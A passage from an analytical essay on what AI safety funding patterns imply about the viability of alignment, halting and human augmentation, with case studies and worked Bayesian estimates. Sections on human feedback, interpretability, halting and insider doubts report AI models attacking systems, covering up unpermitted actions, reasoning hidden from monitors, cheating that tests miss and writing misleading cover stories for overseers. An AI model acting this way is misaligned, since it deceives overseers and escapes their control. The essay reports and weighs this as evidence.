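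Citations also partly measure popularity, so they are closer to a measure of traction than of viability. Because both analyses exclude rejected applications, neither shows how many good ideas the panels turned away. This omission matters a lot for halting and augmentation, since the worry is that funders have overlooked them.

### When a leading scientist dies

The division of work within a field can depend on who happens to lead it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compared the 3,076 subfields they had worked in with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

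After a scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group. Everyone else published about 9% more, which made up for the collaborators' decline within five years. The newcomers had mostly done little work in the subfield before, and much of what they added was important. Their output of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while their output of rarely cited papers didn't rise. NIH grants also fell by about 23% for collaborators and rose by about 12% for the others.

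Few of the dead scientists could have blocked rivals directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on NIH review panels, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous person. They also found signs that fewer outsiders entered a field where the scientist's close collaborators still influenced grants or journals.

Both papers and money moved after a subfield's leader died, though the death itself didn't make the subfield more promising. The earlier allocation must therefore have reflected the leader's presence as well as the merits of the work. The effect on outsiders was fairly small, so most of the allocation probably had other causes. The effect might be larger in AI safety, which is a small field with one dominant funder, but Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different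 structure.

### Neural networks

Neural networks are AI research's own famous example of neglect. They learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. The US Navy funded early work on them in the 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that the simplest networks could not compute some very basic functions, and interest fell. It revived in the late 1980s, when researchers popularised a good way to train networks with several layers, then fell again as other methods did better on the small datasets of the time.

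In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. It got about 15% of them wrong, against 26% for the runner-up. Today every leading AI system is a neural network. Anyone who had judged neural networks by their small share of research money in 2005 would have badly underestimated them.

The story is true, but people retell it because the ending is surprising, so it is a poor guide to how often neglected ideas succeed. Suppose 8 of 20 popular approaches worked, and 10 of 200 neglected ones did. Historians would have more neglected successes to write about, even though a popular approach was eight times as likely to work (40% against 5%). Measuring how well funding predicted success would require also counting the 190 neglected approaches that failed, which few people write about.

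The sceptics of the 1970s may also have been right about their own decade. The 2012 network was trained on more than a million labelled photographs and ran on graphics chips far faster than any computer of 1975. Whether neural networks were viable depended on when they were tried, and the same is true of reprogenetics.

Someone could cite Japan's Fifth Generation project to support the opposite conclusion. Starting in 1982, the Japanese government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers designed for logical reasoning, but the approach never became the basis of advanced AI. As a single case, it proves as little as the neural network case does.

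The history gives some support to Kitcher's argument for keeping a few people on unfashionable methods. From 2004 the Canadian research institute CIFAR funded a small programme that brought neural network researchers together, and it cost very little compared with later spending on the field. This supports giving neglected approaches some money, but it doesn't help a funder decide which of the 200 to prefer.

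### Agent foundations and MIRI

Open Philanthropy recorded its reasons for funding MIRI with unusual frankness, which makes this the easiest case in AI safety for comparing expectations with results. From 2013, MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would think and act. One problem it studied was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

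In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered especially good, and technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the work. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. With one notable exception, the reviewers found the work unimpressive. The advisers compared the work as a whole to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

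The advisers also broadly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed. It thought they would need far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research was going well.

Open Philanthropy rejected the larger grant but gave $500,000 because it thought its own assessment might be wrong, wanted more variety in the field, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on describing the alignment problem. It also counted part of the money as thanks for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) called this its largest grant to date, and expected the grant, a $300,000 donation and continued support from others to help double its research team again.

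A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because one outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to unproved statements very positively. Most of its advisers remained sceptical. Open Philanthropy now thought there was a "nontrivial chance" that the research would prove extremely valuable, and it worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI because it had made other grants in the field. In 2019 it added $2.65 million over two years, though its view of the arguments for and against had changed little.

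Open Philanthropy's written reasons were much better evidence of what it believed than the amounts it gave. Its annual support rose two and a half times between the first grant and the second, mostly because of one person's review. Anyone who saw only the amounts would have thought that Open Philanthropy was becoming convinced.

The grants are also an imperfect measure of support for agent foundations because they were for MIRI's general work. MIRI has said that its main focus between 2017 and 2020 was a new set of alignment projects that relied heavily on engineering. The grants that a theoretical result had helped to win therefore paid partly for these projects.

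Neither line of work led to the solution MIRI wanted. MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy were now its top priority, because it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time. It also closed the agent foundations team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding to continue.

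The advisers' warning about deep learning has held up well. All the leading AI systems are now built with deep learning, and the safety methods that labs use on them draw little on agent foundations. But the advisers weren't neutral. Two of the four, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, worked on deep learning and later co-founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

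An employee of MIRI, giving a personal opinion, still considers the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas became basic to later discussions of agency. That may be true even though the team didn't solve alignment. MIRI's decision shows that its leaders no longer expected to succeed in the time available, but it doesn't show that the research could never succeed. Funders have since returned to theory with far more money, so this kind of work may have quite different results in a few years.

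### Learning from human feedback

Learning from human feedback has had far more practical success. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person looked at pairs of short video clips about 900 times and picked the better one each time, so nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. A model learned to predict these choices, and the training process rewarded the robot for movements that the model rated highly. The researchers hoped people could use the same method to convey goals that are too complicated to write down.

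It is hard to say how much money went into human feedback, because labs did much of the work and don't publish what they spent on it. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 supported the whole organisation, so it doesn't show that the funder favoured this method. Counting papers gives a better idea of how important the method became. It was the largest category in the 2024 count by Delaney and colleagues.

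By then the method had succeeded commercially. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method, and labs now train most chatbots with some version of it.

Human feedback received heavy investment and produced impressive results, but the results came before much of the investment. An outsider who looked at the research in 2024 and concluded that human feedback had a great future would mostly have been seeing results it had already produced.

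The success of human feedback as a safety method is much less clear. People have to be able to tell good answers from bad ones, which gets harder as AI systems take on work that few people can check. If raters can't spot a subtle mistake, they may reward an answer that only looks right. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Labs use many other training methods too, so these incidents don't show that human feedback caused the problem, only that it wasn't enough to prevent it.

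Human feedback therefore achieved the aim of making models much better at following ordinary instructions. It is still unclear whether it helps with systems more capable than the people rating them.

### Interpretability

Researchers did a great deal of work on interpretability before anyone knew whether its most ambitious aim was achievable. It is the largest area of AI safety by conference papers, and Anthropic did much of the work that came from labs. Lindsey describes the long-term aim of Anthropic's team as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking a network into parts that people could interpret and explaining how those parts interacted to produce its behaviour.

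On 3 December 2026 the team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now concentrates on research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic research. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were progressing well. Anthropic has begun to build monitors on these tools, but the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

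Much of Lindsey's explanation concerns urgency. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but newer models can reason more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs people who can investigate misbehaviour after it happens, and an interpretability team is a natural choice for working out what was going on inside a model.

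Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and colleagues reported that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, using experiments to measure progress.

Years of investment in interpretability therefore didn't predict success at its original aim, at least in the time the field now thinks it has. That investment did produce useful tools, some of which might not exist if researchers had cared only about quick applications from the start. Whether interpretability counts as a success depends on which aim it is judged against.

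Funding totals for interpretability are hard to learn from because the area kept its name when its purpose changed. If spending doubles in 2027, an outsider who sees the increase may conclude that experts have become more confident about fully understanding neural networks, when the leading teams have become less confident.

The change doesn't prove that full understanding is impossible, because a team may drop a plan only for lack of time. A team that expected to have 30 years might have kept the old plan.

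### Halting

Halting had very little funding before 2026, and many people assumed that governments and companies would never consider it. MIRI was one of the few organisations that backed it. When its leaders turned to policy in 2024, they had become relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. At the end of that year, MIRI had reserves for about two years and was unsure where later funding would come from (MIRI, 2024).

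Support for limits on AI grew much faster in 2026 than one would have expected from that budget. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

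None of this amounts to a halt. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, and training then resumed under tighter containment. Guterres and Burnham asked for oversight and human control, but neither proposed the kind of ban Bernie Sanders wants. These events increased support for limits on AI, including some support for a halt.

The OpenAI pauses are weaker evidence about whether a halting strategy is viable. Such a strategy needs rival companies and countries to stop together, check on one another and keep to the agreement for years, and nobody has tried that yet. The pauses are still slight evidence against the view that competition makes any pause impossible, because a leading lab stopped some of its most valuable work at short notice. They are consistent with the view that competition keeps pauses short.

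Campaign money doesn't seem to have been the main cause. The September pause followed an incident inside OpenAI. ControlAI had spent years persuading British parliamentarians to take the danger seriously, which may have made Burnham's speech more likely, though that is only a guess. If alarming events were the main cause, halting's small budget was a poor predictor of how much support it would soon have, and a bigger budget might not have brought that support much sooner.

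Money may matter more from now on. A government that suddenly wants a treaty needs a draft, people who understand it and a way to verify that other countries comply. MIRI has supplied a draft, but few organisations work on verification. A strategy can gain support quickly and still fail because nobody funded the preparation.

### How much weight four cases can bear

Four cases are too few to measure how well funders pick winners, and the answer depends heavily on how the cases are scored. Agent foundations can be scored as a correct judgement, because it got modest support and had modest results. Human feedback can also be scored as correct, and halting as a mistake. Interpretability is ambiguous. If it is a success, funders were right in three of the four cases, which is about 1.6 times as likely if they are useful guides, right 70% of the time, as if they do no better than a coin flip.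 If it is a failure, they were right in two, and the ratio falls to about 0.7, which counts against them.

Scoring halting as a mistake also treats its traction in 2026 as success. Nobody has yet tested whether halting is viable, and leaving it out for that reason changes the two ratios to about 2.7 and 1.2. A careful observer could defend any of the four ratios.

The cases are not a random sample either, because they are areas that people in the field know well and that left some record of what researchers or funders expected. The sample omits projects that got a little money, achieved nothing and closed quietly, and good ideas that never found a funder.

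Funding helps to cause the results that people later use to judge it. Suppose two approaches are equally viable, but one has 40 teams and the other has one, and each team has a 5% chance of a notable result in any year. The chance of at least one notable result in a year is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, for the first approach and 5% for the second. An observer would probably conclude that the funders had chosen well, and the next round of funding would favor the first approach again.

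Comparing results per dollar would correct for some of this, but alignment and halting produce different kinds of results. A paper on interpretability and a senator's bill can be compared only by their effect on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can observe yet. Even a signed treaty may seem effective until a country breaks it.

Funders could make the record more useful by writing down their predictions before the results come in. Open Philanthropy partly did this in 2016, when it wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing MIRI's support two or three years later without a stronger case for the research. MIRI's predictions about the reviewers were also on record before the reviews. If grantmakers gave a probability for a specific result with each grant, they could check after a few hundred grants whether results they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

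Lotteries could separate the effect of money from the effect of good judgement. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick out roughly the best fifth of applications and that the NIH then choose among them at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its grant programmes. If an AI safety fund did the same with proposals it could barely tell apart, it could later compare the winners with the losers to see how much difference its money made. The method would work well for comparing alignment teams of similar size, but it would be much harder to use for halting, where there are few organisations to choose from and one treaty would affect everybody, including the losers.

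## Working out how far to change one's mind

Copying, lab incentives and a preference for legible work all pull the likelihood ratio towards 1. Putting rough numbers on these effects shows how much of the original inference is left. The probabilities below are illustrative because nobody has measured them, and anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### Thirteen funders or two

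Someone who gives alignment a 30% chance of being viable starts with odds of 0.43. If each funder is 1.5 times as likely to back alignment when it is viable as when it isn't, and all thirteen funders in Manifund's table chose it independently, their ratios multiply to 1.5¹³, or about 195. That raises the odds to 83 and the probability to about 99%, which is more certainty about an unsolved research problem than a table of grants should give anyone.

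Some of the thirteen don't really favor alignment. Manifund reports that Macroscopic's AI safety work concentrates on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems, and Astralis mostly backs governance and international cooperation. But leaving both out only lowers the answer to 97%.

The judges' independence matters far more. Thirteen judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent judges. The 3.0 effective funders in 2026 also count as about 1.9 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. In both cases, the combined ratio is 1.5 to the power of 1.9, or about 2.2.

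| Assumption (illustrative) | Combined ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen independent funders | 195 | 99% |
| 1.9 judgements | 2.2 | 48% |
| One judgement | 1.5 | 39% |
| The money would flow the same way regardless | 1 | 30% |

Using the effective number as an exponent gives an exact result if the funders' estimates follow a bell curve and every pair is equally correlated. For yes-or-no decisions the result is only a rough approximation, but no plausible correction would restore the 99% figure.

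The 30% also must not depend on the funding. Someone who trusts alignment partly because so many clever people work on it has already used this evidence, and would count it twice by multiplying again.

### Alignment

The 48% is still based on the assumption that funders decide where the money goes by judging what can work. Suppose that in such a world alignment would get most of the money and staff 65% of the time if it were viable and 30% of the time if it weren't. That gives the same ratio of about 2.2.

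Cost, lab incentives and legibility could also put alignment first. Give each of these three reasons a 30% chance of being enough by itself. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is enough is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The probability of seeing alignment in the lead is then:

- if alignment is viable: 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.65 ≈ 88%
- if it isn't: 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.30 ≈ 76%

The ratio is about 1.16, which moves the belief from 30% to 33%.

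The three reasons probably overlap, since the most expensive experiments often produce neat results. If the reasons overlapped completely, the chance that money would go to alignment anyway would be only 30%, and the belief would rise to 39%. So people who accept 1.9 as the number of judgements but disagree about everything else are arguing over a range from 30% to 48%, and most of them should probably end up in the lower half.

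### Halting

Halting gets much less funding than alignment partly because of lab incentives, the tax on foundations' lobbying, the politics of big donors and a shortage of proposals. The gap would be strong evidence against halting if ideal funders had produced it, but these other causes make it weaker evidence.

Suppose there is only a 10% chance that funders chose much as ideal ones would. In that case, they would leave a viable halting strategy this poor 10% of the time and a hopeless one 95% of the time. Otherwise the obstacles decided, and halting would be this poor 95% of the time whether or not it could work. Putting these together:

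- if halting is viable: 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 87%
- if it isn't: 95%

The likelihood ratio is 0.91, so a 30% belief in halting falls to 28%. Someone who put the chance that funders chose near-ideally at 30% instead of 10% would end up at 24%, and someone certain of it would fall to 4%. The result depends much more on how well the funders chose than on the size of the funding gap.

A lot of money for halting would be more informative than a lack of it, because it would be more surprising. On the same numbers, halting would be well funded about 13.5% of the time if it were viable and 5% of the time if it weren't. That is a ratio of 2.7, which would raise the probability that halting is viable from 30% to 54%. The ratio should be smaller if the money came from one rich donor changing their mind than if it followed several separate investigations that all favoured halting.

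Money for restricting AI did become less scarce during 2026. In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that supporters of AI safety were spending more on political campaigns. By then, political action committees in favour of AI safety had become a major funding force, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The committees' main opponent, Leading the Future, had started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but reported no new donations in the third quarter. Candidates who favour regulation don't necessarily favour a halt, so this spending can't justify anything like a rise to 54%.

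### Augmentation

Augmentation's only known funding is one grant round of $2–4 million. Suppose it would have this little funding 92% of the time if it were viable and 97% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95, which lowers the probability that augmentation is viable from 30% to 29%.

There is a reasonable case for a bigger drop. Two of the explanations for halting's lack of funding don't apply here, because no lab would lose its business if parents could have more intelligent children, and a foundation can fund genetics research without owing a tax on lobbying. Someone who thought those two explanations accounted for most of halting's lack of funding might lower the 92% to 75%, which would reduce the belief to 25%.

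A funder who expects AGI soon would ignore reprogenetics even if the genetics were certain to work. If the forecast is right, it is a good reason to doubt the strategy, but it is a single opinion about timing, however many funders share it. Counting each funder's decision as a separate rejection would repeat the mistake that produced 99% for alignment. A donor may also avoid human enhancement because of how it looks.

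The three results don't have to add up to 100%. Two strategies could both be viable, or none could, so a rise for alignment doesn't require a matching fall for the others.

### Why neglect isn't a recommendation

Scarce funding counts in favour of halting only if funders are more likely to underfund it when it could work than when it couldn't. That is possible if the main funders have an interest in avoiding effective restrictions, but it needs a separate argument, because a low total doesn't show it. Without that argument, some supporters of neglected strategies are still tempted to infer that a strategy must be good because funders have overlooked it.

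Anyone who really believes that a lack of funding is evidence that halting is viable should become more pessimistic about halting when it receives funding. Dustin Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI presumably didn't have that effect on halting's supporters.

Neglect can still be a reason to donate. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) makes this sort of case for groups that try to mobilise the public to slow AI down. Gates, who used to do such advocacy full-time, thinks these groups are very underfunded compared with the rest of the field and that more money would be useful within weeks. This is a claim about the return on additional funding. Gates largely assumes that slowing AI is valuable, and most of the post's descriptions of the groups come from the groups themselves.

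Gates also describes how a shortage of money can damage results. An organisation that fears running out may stop trying ambitious things that it could have done well. A grantmaker who later sees its modest record may conclude that the approach doesn't work, when nobody has tried it properly. A poor organisation's modest record is therefore ambiguous evidence about whether its approach works, though slightly less so than its budget.

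### Evidence that would say more

Some observations should change a belief much more than a funding total should, because fewer explanations fit them. The ratios here all concern the claim that alignment is viable.

| Observation (illustrative probabilities) | If viable | If not | Ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A funder leaves after alignment fails a test announced in advance | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 10% |
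| Two separate funders back alignment for different reasons | 45% | 20% | 2.25 | 49% |
| Lab staff doubt that their strongest models are safe to release | 50% | 80% | 0.63 | 21% |
| Alignment gets most of the money and staff | 88% | 76% | 1.16 | 33% |

A funder's departure after a failed test should change one's mind the most, because the funder is giving up something it has defended in public, and because announcing the test beforehand stops anyone from explaining the failure away. The test would have to bear on alignment as a whole, because if one interpretability method failed, a funder could pay for another.

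Funders' public departures have mostly had other causes. The managers who closed the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work, according to Manifund. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived. MIRI's turn away from technical research is a closer example, though MIRI was doing the research rather than funding it. Resolution may one day provide a real case. If its staff published good evidence of why alignment is hard and Coefficient Giving stopped funding alignment as a result, outsiders should pay close attention.

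Agreement between separate funders comes next, provided their reasons differ. If two funders read the same paper and their judgements have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.3 judgements, which would raise a probability of 30% to 42%. If their reasons are unrelated, they count as two and would raise it to 49%. Knowing their reasons also helps to rule out other explanations for the agreement, such as one funder having copied the other.

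The groundwork for halting AI provides a modest example. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin includes international agreements and verification among the subjects it will fund. Astralis backs international cooperation, and Coefficient Giving wants founders to work on treaty verification. Three funders in different places have come to want similar work, but Astralis's homepage quotes Jan Beckers, who finances the GTR fund, so those two are connected. Verification would also be useful for a treaty that only slowed AI down or set safety standards, so a funder can want it without supporting a halt.

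### Speaking and acting against one's interest

People who work at a frontier lab benefit when others believe its products are safe. If they say the products are unsafe, commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the statement, so an outsider should give it more weight.

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One cause was that reinforcement learning rewards cheating that the tests miss. Another was that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable,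 while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

These people's salaries, and often their shares, depend on selling AI, so their doubts are more credible than the same doubts from a campaigner. Some told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. But the sources were anonymous, which spared them most of the personal risk of speaking, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. A company may not mind reports that its models are too powerful to release, since such reports advertise how capable the models are.

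The doubts also concern the models and methods of late 2026. Alignment could be viable and still be in trouble at this stage, as a researcher who thinks the problem is fixable presumably believes. Someone who expected such trouble whether or not alignment is viable might raise the 50% in the table to 70%, and the belief would then fall only to 27%. The companies' replies hardly change the estimate. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

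In July, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) under their own names. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Signing by name is riskier than commenting anonymously, but they didn't ask for a halt, and a slowdown that bound every company would protect each signatory's employer from losing ground. Because they all signed the same text, their signatures are also much weaker evidence than 1,171 separate judgements would be.

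The statements the labs' leaders made on 12 September are an even clearer example of dependent opinions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace at 10 a.m. in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk agreed an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m. All three were responding to Amodei's essay. They may have held these views for months, but an outsider who saw only the four announcements should count them as little more than one independent opinion.

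They also may not have been speaking against their interests. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Albergotti (*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, 2026) argued that an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be a good sales pitch anyway. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

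Sacks's dare was a fair test, and by the end of November both companies had at least partly met it. OpenAI had paused some of its training in September. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it must wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to research how to make later models more capable.

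These actions are better evidence than the September statements because the companies lost time against their competitors by taking them. They are evidence that the leaders take the danger seriously, but a lab that expected alignment to succeed with a few more months of work would do the same. A delay of years would be much harder to explain by that expectation.

Donations can also help test whether people mean what they say. Brockman helped finance a committee that aimed to discourage AI regulation, then joined Altman in November in proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. He may have changed his mind, but a large donation to supporters of regulation would be better evidence of that than an essay.

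One person's statements can deserve different weights, depending on whether they serve his interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. His opinion that a halt is infeasible protects his company, so it deserves less weight than his admission, against its interests, that the industry must slow down.

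Amodei's argument can still be right, and an outsider has to judge it on its merits. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China clearly meant to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. The two men disagree about how long alignment will take and what China would accept, and data on grants can't settle either question.

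### A checklist

| Step | Common mistake |
|---|---|
| Write down a starting probability that ignores the funding | Starting from a belief that the funding has already shaped |
| State the observation once, with its date | Counting alignment's large share and halting's small one as two separate facts |
| Estimate how many independent judgements lie behind the money | Multiplying by the same ratio for every name on a list |
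| Ask how likely the same funding would be if the strategy couldn't work | Noticing only that the funding fits the claim |
| Treat a lack of money as a weak sign against a strategy | Reading a blank in a database as a refusal, or neglect as a hidden merit |
| Look for departures, separate reasons and costly actions | Assuming that every alarming statement from a lab is against its interest |
| Multiply the odds, then repeat with less convenient numbers | Quoting one answer as if somebody had measured it |
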